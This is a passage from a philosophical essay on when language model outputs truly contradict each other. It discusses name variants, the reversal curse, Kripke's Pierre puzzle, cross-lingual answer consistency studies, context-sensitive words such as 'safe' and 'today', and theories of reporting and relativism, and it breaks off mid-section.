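Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied how models answer when only the name in a question changes. They took 14,672 facts, such as a person's occupation or place of birth, from the public database Wikidata. They found other names for each subject in Wikipedia's redirects, which send readers who type "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. They then asked about each fact using the article's title and using each of the other names, which gave 15,888 pairs of questions with the same correct answer. They called the dataset RedirectQA and used it to test 13 models, all much weaker than today's leading ones.

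The table gives one example of each broad type of name, with answers from Pythia-12B, an openly available model that was not trained as an assistant.

| Type of change | Names in the question | Answers | Consistency across the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative name or abbreviation | David Guetta / Jack Back | DJ / actor | Lowest |
| Common error | Stan Coveleski / Stan Covaleski | baseball player / actor | Usually in between |
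| Spelling variant | J. M. Coetzee / J M Coetzee | Cape Town / Cape Town | Highest |

The models had particular trouble with initialisms such as "NYT" and less with long versions of names. The effect sometimes went the other way, as when Pythia-12B gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one when the question called him Pepillo II. In several model families, larger models tended to be more consistent, though not always. The overall pattern stayed largely the same when the questions were reworded.

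Nishida and colleagues report exact counts for a pilot study in which they added redirects to an older set of questions. Pythia-12B was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. The remaining pairs count as consistent, but they include many where it was wrong both times. The counts imply that it answered correctly under the Wikipedia title in 7,106 pairs, and that changing the name made about 40% of those answers wrong.

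Some of these flips are not cases of accepting one sentence and rejecting another. "Actor" is the wrong answer for Jack Back, but someone can be both an actor and a DJ, so a model that gives this answer need not reject the claim that Jack Back is a DJ. A wrong answer may also be a guess, which reflects no attitude. The flip rate is therefore only a loose guide to how often a model's attitudes conflict, even before we ask whether the names differ in sense.

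Nishida and colleagues tested whether Pythia-12B knew that two names belonged together by asking questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" It said yes to 33% of the true pairs and no to 71% of the false ones, an average accuracy of 52%, when guessing would give 50%. So it may have been in roughly the position of the ancient astronomer. But its answers to these questions did not explain the flips. It was worse at recognising spelling variants than alternative names, yet its factual answers were more consistent across spelling variants.

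There is also evidence that the model did not learn about each name separately. For models with public training data, Nishida and colleagues counted how often the training text mentioned a person or thing under any name, and how often it used the particular name in the question. For Pythia-12B and names that were not Wikipedia titles, accuracy had a correlation of 0.15 with the total count when they controlled for the particular name's count, and 0.06 with the particular name's count when they controlled for the total. Both correlations are small, but the first suggests that facts learned under one name can help with questions that use another.

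### The reversal curse

A model can also fail to recall a fact when given a name if it learned the fact with the name after the description. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts in a single order, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne." The model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, as in training, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. For facts it had learned with the name first, it scored 50% in the same order and 0% in reverse, where it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one.

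They found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given those parents' names, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him as her son.

"Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" and "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" clearly have the same content. Nobody who understands both could reasonably accept one and doubt the other. GPT-4 also handled the reversal without difficulty when the original sentence was in its context, so that it could consider the two together. It failed only when it had to recall the fact from training, which looks like a lapse rather than a reasonable doubt.

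Swapping two terms is not always a fair test of this. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that the slogan "A is B, so B is A" is misleading, because the reverse question has to use the correct inverse relation. "Ana is Ben's mother" implies that Ben is Ana's child, not that Ben is Ana's mother.

Later work mostly supports the view that the problem is recall. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, a much smaller gap than GPT-4's, though on different questions. When the study's 13 models chose from several answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. Letting models reason before answering also narrowed the gap in recall. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*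 (2026) found that models failed at reversal just as badly for symmetric relations, where the same relation holds in both directions. It attributes the problem to models producing text from left to right. Training the same model on both orders almost eliminated the difference.

Other changes to training help too. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success on reversed questions from near zero to 50% by adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to its training data. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden parts of each sentence. This raised accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities from near zero to 86% for one model and 45% for another. Accuracy fell back to zero if the training never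 required a model to predict the name at the start of the original sentence.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined the trained models' internal activity. The activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reverse, and a simple classifier could not find a consistent step from one to the other. They conclude that the models had probably stored the two directions as separate entries. Separate storage does not give the two sentences different contents, just as a phone number written in two notebooks is still one phone number. But a model could update one entry and leave the other unchanged, and its outputs would then contradict each other.

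### The Twain pair

The Twain pair is "Mark Twain was born in Missouri" and "Samuel Clemens was not born in Missouri". A reader who has never heard of the pen name could rationally accept both. On Frege's view, the names therefore differ in sense, and the second output denies a different thought from the one the first expresses, so the pair does not meet the denial condition by itself.

The two outputs still come very close to contradicting each other. If we add the premise "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens", the first output implies that Samuel Clemens was born in Missouri, which the second denies. Any capable model will confirm, if asked, that the two names belong to one man. A Fregean can then say that the model's quasi-beliefs conflict, even though the two outputs do not contradict each other without the extra premise.

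On the Millian view, as on Jago's account, the pair is a contradiction whether or not the speaker knows about the pen name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* describes a plausible principle of Kripke's, that people believe the content of any sentence they sincerely, reflectively and competently accept. The difficulty for the Millian view is that, if this principle holds, a reader who accepts both outputs believes a content and its denial but may still be perfectly rational. Branquinho observes that a Millian can accept this result and reject Evans's principle instead.

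Millians and Fregeans can agree in practice about a model that knows the pen name. A Fregean can count the pair as a contradiction, as with a pair of contraries, because the inference is short and the model accepts the premise it needs. The two views give different counts when the model does not know that both names refer to one person. If such a model says that David Guetta is a DJ and that Jack Back is not, a Millian counts a contradiction, while a Fregean counts one mistake.

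## The same question in two languages

Suppose a model tells an English-speaking user "Yes, that dose is safe" and a French-speaking user "Non, cette dose n'est pas sûre", about the same drug and the same patient. The two answers seem to contradict each other, since a sentence and its translation ought to have the same content. But in 1979 Saul Kripke described a man who gives conflicting answers in French and English without making a logical error, and some researchers now argue that the closest words in two languages can express different claims.

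### Kripke's story of Pierre

Pierre grows up in France and speaks only French. He hears good things about a distant city called Londres and concludes "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to an unattractive part of London and picks up English from neighbours who know no French and call the city "London". He dislikes most of what he sees of it, so he says "London is not pretty". He never realises that Londres and London are the same city, and he still assents to the French sentence.

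Two principles turn this story into a puzzle. Salmon, in *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, states them roughly as follows:

- *Disquotation.* If a normal speaker of English reflects and sincerely assents to "*p*", that speaker believes that *p*. The same goes for French.
- *Translation.* If a sentence expresses a truth in one language, any literal translation of it expresses a truth in the other language.

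The puzzle then takes five steps:

1. Pierre sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie".
2. By disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
3. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
4. Pierre sincerely assents to "London is not pretty".
5. By disquotation in English, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

Pierre therefore believes a content and its denial, even though he reasons well. In Kripke's words, he "lacks information, not logical acumen". His case conflicts with the plausible claim that no logically competent person believes contradictory things, which Sider calls the logical principle in *Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*.

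A stronger version of disquotation adds that a speaker who believes that *p*, and is not hiding it, will be disposed to assent to "*p*". Pierre will not assent to "London is pretty", so this version implies that he does not believe that London is pretty, but by step 3 he does believe it. This time the contradiction is in our own description of Pierre, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

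Kripke used the puzzle to defend the Millian view of names. Critics say this view lets us swap "Mark Twain" for "Samuel Clemens" in reports of what people believe, with absurd results. Kripke replied that the same absurdities arise in Pierre's case without any rule for swapping names. They don't depend on translation either, because Peter's confusion about Paderewski raises the same problem in English alone.

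### What Pierre believes

Salmon accepts the conclusion that Pierre has contradictory beliefs. A normal speaker of French takes "Londres est jolie" to express that London is pretty. To assent sincerely is to assent because one believes what one takes the sentence to express. So Pierre believes that London is pretty, and the same reasoning about English shows that he also believes it is not. On this account, we need to reject only the stronger version of disquotation.

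Salmon's more recent article, *À Propos de Pierre, Does He . . . or Doesn't He?* (Salmón, 2023), explains why this does not make Pierre irrational. People grasp a content in some particular way, which Salmon calls a guise:

*x* believes *p* if and only if *x* grasps *p* under some guise *g* and inwardly assents to *p* under *g*.

Pierre assents to the content under one guise and rejects it under another, and he cannot tell that both are guises of the same content. The account also covers the case where Pierre has no opinion about "London is pretty". He would then believe the content under the French guise and suspend judgement under the English one. The drawback is that people can be wrong about what they fail to believe. Pierre would say in English that he does not think London is pretty, and he would be mistaken, because he believes it under the French guise.

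A Fregean can say instead that "Londres" and "London" have different senses for Pierre, so that what he accepts in French is not what he denies in English. Pierre then doesn't contradict himself, but the account makes translation harder to explain. We would ordinarily translate "Londres est jolie" as "London is pretty". Salmon objects that one solution of this kind accepts that translation but has to reject the equally ordinary translation of "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" as "Pierre believes that London is pretty". *Translating Utterances, Reporting Beliefs* discusses a proposal that a translation must preserve "cognitive content", but favors keeping the ordinary translation and giving a fuller report of the belief. The fuller report might be that Pierre believes the parts of London he has seen in pictures are pretty, which is compatible with the rest being ugly.

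Other philosophers don't attribute either belief to Pierre. According to Salmon, Kripke leaned towards saying that it is neither true nor false that Pierre believes London is pretty. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues that nothing justifies ascribing either belief to him, and that he may well have neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes contextualist theories, on which the truth of a belief report depends partly on how the believer thinks of the matter. "Pierre believes that London is pretty" could then be true in a conversation about the opinions he expresses in French and false in one about those he expresses in English.

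Salmon's answer seems the most natural for assertions, whatever we say about belief. A bilingual Londoner who heard both of Pierre's remarks would tell him that he had contradicted himself, and would attribute the contradiction to ignorance rather than bad reasoning.

### A model can translate, and Pierre cannot

A model can be much like Pierre. Its answers may be consistent within French and within English but conflict between the two languages, and there may be nothing in either conversation that reveals the conflict.

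The main difference is that Pierre does not know that "Londres" translates as "London". Most current models will translate both sentences correctly if asked. This weakens the Fregean defence, because someone who knows that one sentence translates the other cannot rationally accept the first and doubt the second.

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) built a test around this point in *From Form(s) to Meaning*. They had GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, translate each question into another language, then compared its answers to the two versions. The score was the share of questions on which the two answers agreed, whether or not they were right. For example, if the correct answer is Rabat, "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German still count as consistent. GPT-3.5 gave many inconsistent answers, even about simple facts. The model is long out of date, but the design is still useful. Because the model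 translated the questions itself, its inconsistencies probably didn't arise, as Pierre's did, from not knowing that the two versions meant the same thing.

Even so, a model that can translate a sentence on request may not use that ability when it answers a question. We would call this a lapse, like the accountant's arithmetic error. Another of Kripke's variations suggests a way to test whether a model can connect the two names. Suppose Pierre also accepts, in French, that if New York is pretty then London is pretty too. Together with "London is not pretty", this implies that New York is not pretty, but Pierre cannot draw that conclusion because he does not know that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. We could give a model both the French premise and the English one. If it draws the conclusion, it can connect the names, and a conflict between its French and English answers elsewhere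 is probably a lapse.

Disquotation is also harder to apply to a model. It requires a speaker to reflect before assenting, but a single output may result from a random draw. To find out what a model is disposed to say in each language, we need to ask the question many times or remove the randomness.

### How often the answer changes with the language

Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, asked four models questions about capitals, citizenship, occupations and other facts in English, German, Spanish, Swedish, Bulgarian and Korean. Each model answered each question ten times at each of two levels of randomness, with varied wording. Another model then put the answers into a standard English form so that Manev could compare how often each one appeared.

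The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon distance. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of each answer in two languages, and *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, the distance is

√(½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)).

The distance is 0 when each answer has the same share in both languages and 1 when the two languages have no answer in common. Suppose a model is asked ten times in each language for the chess champion Boris Spassky's country of citizenship. If it answers France all ten times in English, but France nine times and Russia once in Bulgarian, the distance is already 0.23.

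The average distance across questions ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean. The worked example shows that averages of this size could come from small shifts on many questions or large shifts on a few. Some of the distance must be noise, since two batches of ten answers in the same language would rarely match exactly. But Manev found the same pattern at both levels of randomness.

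These figures do not measure contradiction, because Manev chose questions with several correct answers and told the models to give only one. Spassky was born in the Soviet Union and later became a French citizen, so different answers about him can both be right. The average distance was 0.41 for questions about occupations, where many people have more than one, but only 0.13 for questions about capitals, where there is usually a single answer.

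Manev also tested whether a model can give in English the answers it favours in another language. He prompted one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, to answer English questions from the perspective of a typical person in Germany, Spain or Bulgaria. In eight of nine comparisons, its English answers moved towards those it gave in that country's language. So at least part of the difference between languages comes from which answer the model selects, not from what it has stored.

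Switzerland publishes official information about each federal vote in German, French, Italian and Romansh. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models the short official summaries of 48 votes held between 2021 and 2026 and asked whether they would vote yes or no, with randomness set to zero. The table shows five of the eight models compared.

| Model | Same answer in every language | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
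|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Coin tosses would give the same answer in all four languages on 12.5% of the votes, so even Mistral did much better than chance. Grok's score is less impressive than it looks because it voted no so often that four unrelated sets of answers with the same yes rates would have agreed on about 61% of the votes. GPT-5.4 split its votes almost evenly between yes and no, so its 97.9% is stronger evidence of consistency. Memorized results may have raised that score, though, since its German answers also matched the real outcome on 47 of the 48 votes.

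Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions, and because the comparison leaves refusals out, its 82% is based on about 28 answers. The gaps between the models' German and French answers did not track those between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons, so the models were not simply adopting the politics of each language group. A model that recommends yes in German and no in Italian gives speakers of the two languages incompatible advice about the same proposal, even though a vote is not quite an assertion.

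### When the sources disagree

Many models now look up documents before they answer, and documents in different languages may conflict. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, WALDO, to test how models respond to such conflicts. It has about 12,000 question-and-answer pairs based on Wikipedia articles in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali and their English counterparts. For each model, the researchers kept only questions about facts that postdated its training and that it got wrong without the articles, so its answers had to come mostly from the articles.

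Each model saw both articles, in random order, and only the language of the question changed. When the English article lacked the fact, the five closed models, including GPT-5.5, did about equally well in either language, but three small open models did 12 to 18 percentage points worse when the question was in English. When Ki and colleagues changed the English article to give a conflicting name, number, date or other detail, all eight models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the non-English article's answer 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that article's language than when it was in English. The preference reversed and stayed about as strong when Ki and colleagues swapped the two accounts between the articles.

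The closed models succeeded in the first condition, so they could use an article in another language. Their conflicting answers in the second condition therefore look like a choice between sources, and ignorance like Pierre's does not explain them. A better answer would tell the user that the sources disagree.

Further training of the small open models nearly removed the preference. For Llama 3.1, the gap fell from 63.0 points to 1.5. But this training rewarded the answer given in the article before the researchers altered it, and when real sources disagree, nobody could supply that answer in advance.

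### When both answers may be true

So far we have assumed that the two questions have the same content. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, argue that this is sometimes false even with the best possible translation. Their example is "knows how to" and its usual Japanese counterpart, which uses the verb *shitte-iru*.

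Mizumoto and colleagues use two stories from an earlier study by Mizumoto. In one, someone who has never skied studies skiing from textbooks and videos. In the other, someone gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without any training. In the earlier study, English and Japanese speakers said whether each person knew how to ski or sing. In 2024, Mizumoto and colleagues asked four chatbots the same questions, usually five times each and sometimes ten.

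| Who said yes | Ski, English | Ski, Japanese | Singing, English | Singing, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 68% | 79% | 17% |
| Copilot | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Mizumoto and colleagues conclude from the results for people that the two phrases express different concepts. Both groups read the same stories, so they had the same facts. A cultural explanation would have to make Japanese speakers more willing than English speakers to say that someone knows how to ski, but less willing to say that someone knows how to sing, and no known difference between the groups does this. If the two phrases expressed one concept, most speakers of one language would be wrong about an everyday phrase of their own. Roughly, the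 English phrase is about being able to do something, and the Japanese phrase is about knowing how one ought to do it. "She knows how to ski" can then be false in English while its usual Japanese translation is true.

To check the translations, Mizumoto and colleagues had DeepL and ChatGPT-4o translate a range of "know how" sentences in both directions, five times each. The results were nearly always still "know how" sentences. This shows that the English and Japanese phrases are the standard translations of each other, but it cannot show that they have the same content. Kripke's translation principle covers only literal translations, which Salmon defines as those that preserve content. If Mizumoto and colleagues are right, the standard translation here is not literal, so we cannot use the principle to derive a contradiction from a "no" in English and a "yes" in Japanese.

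Mizumoto and colleagues describe a conflict between two norms for training a model. *Cross-linguistic consistency* requires the same answer in every language, while *folk consistency* requires the answer that ordinary speakers of each language would give. No model can satisfy both in the skiing story. The researchers leave open which norm should take priority, but if the concepts differ, there is a good case for folk consistency. A model that said "no" in both languages would be using one of the phrases incorrectly, and its matching answers would not express the same content.

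The chatbots' answers are only weak evidence that any model had two separate concepts. Copilot matched the majority of people in both stories. But in Japanese it answered "no" to a swimming story that the researchers had written as an exact analogue of the skiing story. When they pointed out that its English and Japanese answers differed, its replies treated the difference as a mistake to correct. Gemini's replies sometimes defended the difference, but gave no consistent reason for it. Its answers about singing were the opposite of what people say.

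### Telling a different concept from a different fact

The simplest check is to state all the relevant facts in the prompt, as the skiing story does. If the two answers differ because the model has stored different facts for each language, the disagreement should disappear. If it remains, the model may be using a different concept in each language, although misreading the prompt or a preference for one answer could also explain it.

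Breaking the question into smaller ones that avoid the disputed word also helps. In the skiing story, we could ask in both languages whether the person could get down a slope without falling, and whether she could describe how to turn. If these answers match but the answers about whether she "knows how to ski" differ, that would suggest the phrase means different things in the two languages. Different answers about the slope would suggest a disagreement about the facts.

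A real difference in concept should also show up in similar cases and resemble the way native speakers use the words. Copilot's answers about skiing do resemble native speakers' usage, but the difference does not carry over to its answer about swimming. Another useful check is to keep the language fixed, as Manev's results for Gemma illustrate. The German perspective changed Gemma's answers to questions that were still in English, so a difference between English and German words cannot explain those changes.

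To compare the two answers about the dose, we could give the model the same trial results in English and French and ask how often the drug causes serious harm. If the rates it gives differ, the outputs conflict about a fact. If the rates match but the outputs still disagree about whether the dose is safe, we should check how much risk "safe" and "sûre" each allow before we count a contradiction.

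## Same words, different claims: how context fixes content

Two English speakers can also differ in how much risk they accept when they call something "safe". A cancer specialist may call a dose safe when a parent at home would not. Whether the outputs in the dose pair conflict therefore depends on what each sentence means in its own conversation.

### Character and content

In *Demonstratives* (1989), the philosopher David Kaplan distinguishes content from *character*, the fixed rule that competent speakers learn for a word. The rule for "today", for example, is that it refers to the day on which someone uses it. Kaplan represents both content and character as functions. A sentence's character takes a context and gives a content, and the content takes a possible situation and gives a truth value.

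Suppose a model writes "The clinic is closed today" on Sunday and "The clinic is not closed today" on Monday. "Today" has the same character both times, but it refers to Sunday in the first output and Monday in the second, so the contents differ and both outputs can be true.

The rule picks out a day, a place or a person but does not become part of the claim. Someone who says "I wish I were not speaking now" wants that particular person to be silent at that particular moment. They are not wishing for an impossible situation in which whoever is speaking is not speaking.

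A speaker can know the rule and still be unable to tell whether two contents are the same. Kaplan observes that people can lose track of the days, or use "here" twice without recognising that they are in the same place. Models are often in this position, because their only information about the date is what the context contains. If the instructions leave the date out, a model may write as if it were still the year its training data ended. "Today" still refers to the actual day. If a model writes "Today is Tuesday" on a Saturday, the output is false and contradicts the output "Today is not Tuesday" produced that same Saturday.

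The content of stored text is harder to determine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Indexicals* mentions recorded messages such as "I am not here now", which seem to make sense only if "now" refers to the time when someone hears them. If a website saves the output "The clinic is open today" and displays it a week later, it is unclear which day "today" refers to.

### Words that need more than a date

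Philosophers called contextualists think many other words depend on context too. On their view, "tall" depends on a comparison, since a giraffe can be tall for an animal and short for a giraffe. "Safe" depends on the patient, the situation and the level of acceptable risk.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology*, contextualists hold that how good someone's evidence must be for "they know" to be true depends on the context in which the sentence is said. The philosopher Keith DeRose supports this with two cases about whether a bank is open on Saturday. When little depends on the answer, a speaker says "I know it is". When a lot depends on it, the same speaker, with the same evidence, says "I don't know". DeRose thinks both remarks would seem true to almost everyone, which, as Schaffer and Knobe point out, is an empirical claim. DeRose also holds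 that two such remarks are compatible only if the speakers have different practical concerns and are not arguing with each other. Two users in separate conversations could meet these conditions, but a user who disputes a model's answer would not.

Short answers depend on context even more, because "Yes" makes no claim without a question. Andreev (2026), in *Semantic Chains*, requires that the full content of a short answer be uniquely recoverable from the question and the surrounding information. "In the park" passes this test as an answer to "Where is David?" If a user asks "Is that dose safe, or should I halve it?" and the model replies "Yes", the answer fails, and we cannot say what a later "No" would contradict.

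For a model, the user's question usually supplies most of these values. The system's instructions supply others. They may include the date, and a hospital's instructions might say that every user is a nurse asking about adult patients. Facts about the user may come from earlier turns or from a memory that the service keeps between conversations. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) also lists tools and the software that runs the model among the things that affect the model's behaviour.

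Sometimes the context lacks information that the answer depends on. Suppose a user asks whether a dose is safe for their daughter without giving her age, and the model answers "Yes, that dose is safe" after reasoning about a typical adult. The answer is still about the daughter, because the user asked about her, and it is false if the dose is too high for her. "For a healthy adult, yes" would have been a different claim, which could still be true.

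### Two patients and two doses

This table adds details to the dose pair. In each row, the first user reads "Yes, that dose is safe" and the second reads "No, that dose is not safe". The drug is always paracetamol.

| First user's question | Second user's question | Do the answers conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mg for a healthy adult | 1,000 mg for a two-year-old | No, the patients and doses differ |
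| 1,000 mg for a healthy adult | 1,000 mg for a two-year-old | No, the patients differ |
| 1,000 mg for a healthy adult who has taken nothing else today | 1,000 mg for the same adult, who has already taken 4,000 mg today | No, the circumstances differ |
| 120 mg tonight for Mia, who is two, weighs 12 kg and has taken nothing else today | The same question about Mia, asked by her other parent | Yes |

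In the last row, both answers concern the same child, amount and evening, so one denies what the other asserts. We could still try to reconcile them by supposing that "safe" meant "unlikely to cause lasting harm" in one conversation and "free of side effects" in the other. That would be reasonable if one parent had asked about side effects. If nothing in either conversation suggests different standards, we should count the conflict as real, because assuming a hidden difference like this could excuse almost any contradiction.

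### Reporting what someone said

Mia's father might tell her mother, "The model said that 120 mg is safe for Mia." The model's words were "Yes, that dose is safe", but his report is correct. Davidson, in *On Saying That*, explains how this can be. He analyses "Galileo said that the Earth moves" as two utterances:

Galileo said that. The Earth moves.

In "Galileo said that the Earth moves", the word "that" refers to the utterance that follows it, "The Earth moves". The report is true if Galileo and the reporter are "samesayers", meaning that something Galileo uttered, such as "Eppur si muove", says the same thing as the reporter's "The Earth moves". In practice, this suggests testing two outputs by asking whether one person could correctly report both with the same sentence.

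A report may need a different tense from the original statement because time has passed. If a model writes "The clinic is open" on Monday, we would normally say on Tuesday that it said the clinic *was* open. Biro (2021), in *What Galileo Said*, objects that Davidson's version misreports speakers because it cannot adjust the tense as an ordinary report does.

Davidson does not define samesaying, and he doubts that it has sharp boundaries. Suppose someone says "There's a hippopotamus in the refrigerator" and then explains that it is roundish, has a wrinkled skin and costs a dime, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. At some point we should stop reporting that he said there was a hippopotamus there and conclude that he means an orange. Davidson thinks that in a range of cases nothing settles whether a speaker has strange beliefs or uses a word strangely. Similarly, if a model's output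 called a dose "safe" and then added that the patient would need a week in hospital afterwards, there might be nothing to settle whether the output made a strange claim about the dose or used "safe" strangely.

In *Towards Statement Identity*, Ginsberg thinks that "saying the same thing" is too loose a test. Someone who tells one person that the cat is purring and another that the bookcase is purring has, in a sense, said the same thing twice: that something is purring. Ginsberg therefore counts two statements as the same only if they refer to the same things and have the same presuppositions and entailments. "The gang runs whisky from Windsor through Detroit" and "The gang runs whisky from Detroit through Windsor" refer to the same gang and cities, but only the first entails that the gang smuggles whisky into the United States.

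### Using reports to argue that context does little

Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore use reports to argue against contextualism. On their view, *semantic minimalism*, only a few obvious words depend on context. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity*, they call these words the Basic Set, which includes "I", "that", "today" and "local". In *A Tall Tale*, they describe two tests for whether a word belongs in the set.

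The first test is whether someone in a different context can report a sentence by repeating its words. If Sarah-Jane says "I went to Ottawa", Rich cannot report this as "Sarah-Jane said that I went to Ottawa", so "I" depends on context. But if a speaker says "Rudolf is tall" while discussing giraffes, someone who doesn't know that Rudolf is a giraffe can correctly report, "She said that Rudolf is tall."

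The second test is whether we can combine sentences from different contexts. If "Yesterday John left" and "Yesterday Bill left" were true on different occasions, it doesn't follow that anyone could truly say "Yesterday John and Bill left". But we can say that Mount Everest, the Empire State Building and the basketball player Kobe Bryant are all tall. Cappelen and Lepore conclude that "tall" has the same content in every context, and they say the same of "know", "good" and "red".

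Contextualists can reply that the report depends on context too. Wieland (2010), in *Context Sensitivity and Indirect Reports*, discusses a case in which Anne says "The apple is red" twice, first while sorting apples by skin colour and later while looking for a fungus that turns the flesh red. Afterwards, someone in a dark kitchen wants a ripe apple and asks whether the one on the shelf is red. A friend answers, "Anne said that the apple is red." The hungry person bites into a diseased apple and has good reason to complain, because the friend repeated Anne's words without conveying what she had said.

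A minimalist could answer that the friend's report was true but misleading. Wieland's more serious objection is that the argument is circular. If "red" depends on context, the friend's report might mean that Anne called the skin red, that she called the flesh red, or merely that she called the apple red in some unspecified way. Only the third reading supports minimalism, and we have no reason to choose it unless we already accept that people report such minimal contents. This objection seems right to me, so being able to repeat someone's words does not show that the words still express the same claim.

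The dispute makes less difference to counting contradictions than we might expect, because Cappelen and Lepore separate a sentence's content from what a speaker asserts with it. They think one utterance asserts indefinitely many things, some of which can depend on who reports the utterance. A minimalist can therefore agree that the model told one user that 1,000 mg was safe for an adult and another that it was not safe for a toddler. But if the model also asserted that 1,000 mg is safe, with no patient specified, it would have contradicted itself in the second row of the table, which is hard to believe.

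Odrowąż-Sypniewska (2012), in *What Is Said and Indirect Speech Reports*, argues that this generous view of what speakers say is incompatible with one of the tests. If a correct report can convey almost anything a speaker got across, its correctness is weak evidence of the sentence's content.

### Taste, likelihood and value

Suppose a model tells one user "Vegemite is tasty" and another "Vegemite is not tasty". A contextualist would say that each claim is partly about someone's tastes, so both may be true. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, objects that this view fails to account for the disagreement. If "Apples are delicious" means that they taste good to the speaker, then two people who argue about apples disagree no more than two people who say "My name is John" and "My name is not John".

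Some contextualists reply that the people in a conversation share a standard, so one person denies exactly what the other asserts. This reply can't explain disagreement between outputs from separate conversations. MacFarlane describes two research groups that study different evidence about an epidemic. One concludes that the epidemic is likely to have come from birds, and the other that this is not likely. The groups have never spoken, yet both would accept that their conclusions disagree. Two instances of a model that read different documents could easily produce the same pair of conclusions.

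MacFarlane's alternative is relativism, on which the two sides assert and deny the same content, but whether a claim is accurate depends on the standards of the person assessing it. *Relativism* (2011) compares this with an intermediate view called nonindexical contextualism:

| View | Do the outputs assert and deny one content? | Whose taste matters? | Can both be accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | No | The speaker's, as part of the claim | Yes |
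| Nonindexical contextualism | Yes | The speaker's, as a standard for judging the claim | Yes |
| Relativism | Yes | The assessor's | Not for any single assessor |

The last row follows from the relativist rule. A reader who likes Vegemite applies that taste to both outputs, so for that reader the first is accurate and the second is inaccurate. The reverse is true for a reader who hates it.

The middle row shows that asserting and denying the same content does not always produce a contradiction. A difference in time can also prevent one. MacFarlane considers the view that "Joe is sitting" has the same content at every hour but is true at some hours and false at others. On that view, someone who asserts it at two o'clock does not disagree with someone who denies it at three. MacFarlane therefore adds a requirement that the assertion and the denial cannot both be accurate, but he admits that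 the resulting account is still imperfect. Suppose Mary accepts at noon that the number of flies in the room is odd or even, and Tom rejects this at midnight. Tom must be wrong, so the requirement is met, but the two do not disagree because they are talking about different times.

A contextualist also has to say whose taste a model's output is about, since the model has never eaten anything. The two outputs are compatible if each is about the tastes its user has described, but they conflict if both are about what most people enjoy. Capraru's *Objective Truth in Matters of Taste* tries to explain how two people can disagree about taste with neither more mistaken than the other, using a contextualist theory in which truth is not relative.

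Moral judgements raise the same choice, but it matters more for them. If a model tells one user that eating meat is wrong and another that it isn't, a contextualist can say that the two answers apply different moral standards. Most people who argue about meat would reject that description, because they think the other side is mistaken. Many philosophers also think that moral claims are simply true or false, which is harder to believe of claims about how Vegemite tastes. On that view, the two outputs contradict each other whatever standards the users hold.

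### Rephrasings that change the claim

Researchers often test models by rewording a question, but the results are hard to interpret if the rewording changes what the question asks. One line of research starts from a failure reported in *Belief in the Machine* (2024). When a user wrote "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and asked "Do I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis?", GPT-4o replied that this was undeterminable. According to Nature Asia's summary of the published study, models released from May 2024 onward were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, but only 1.6% less likely when the belief was attributed to someone else, as in "Mary believes that…".

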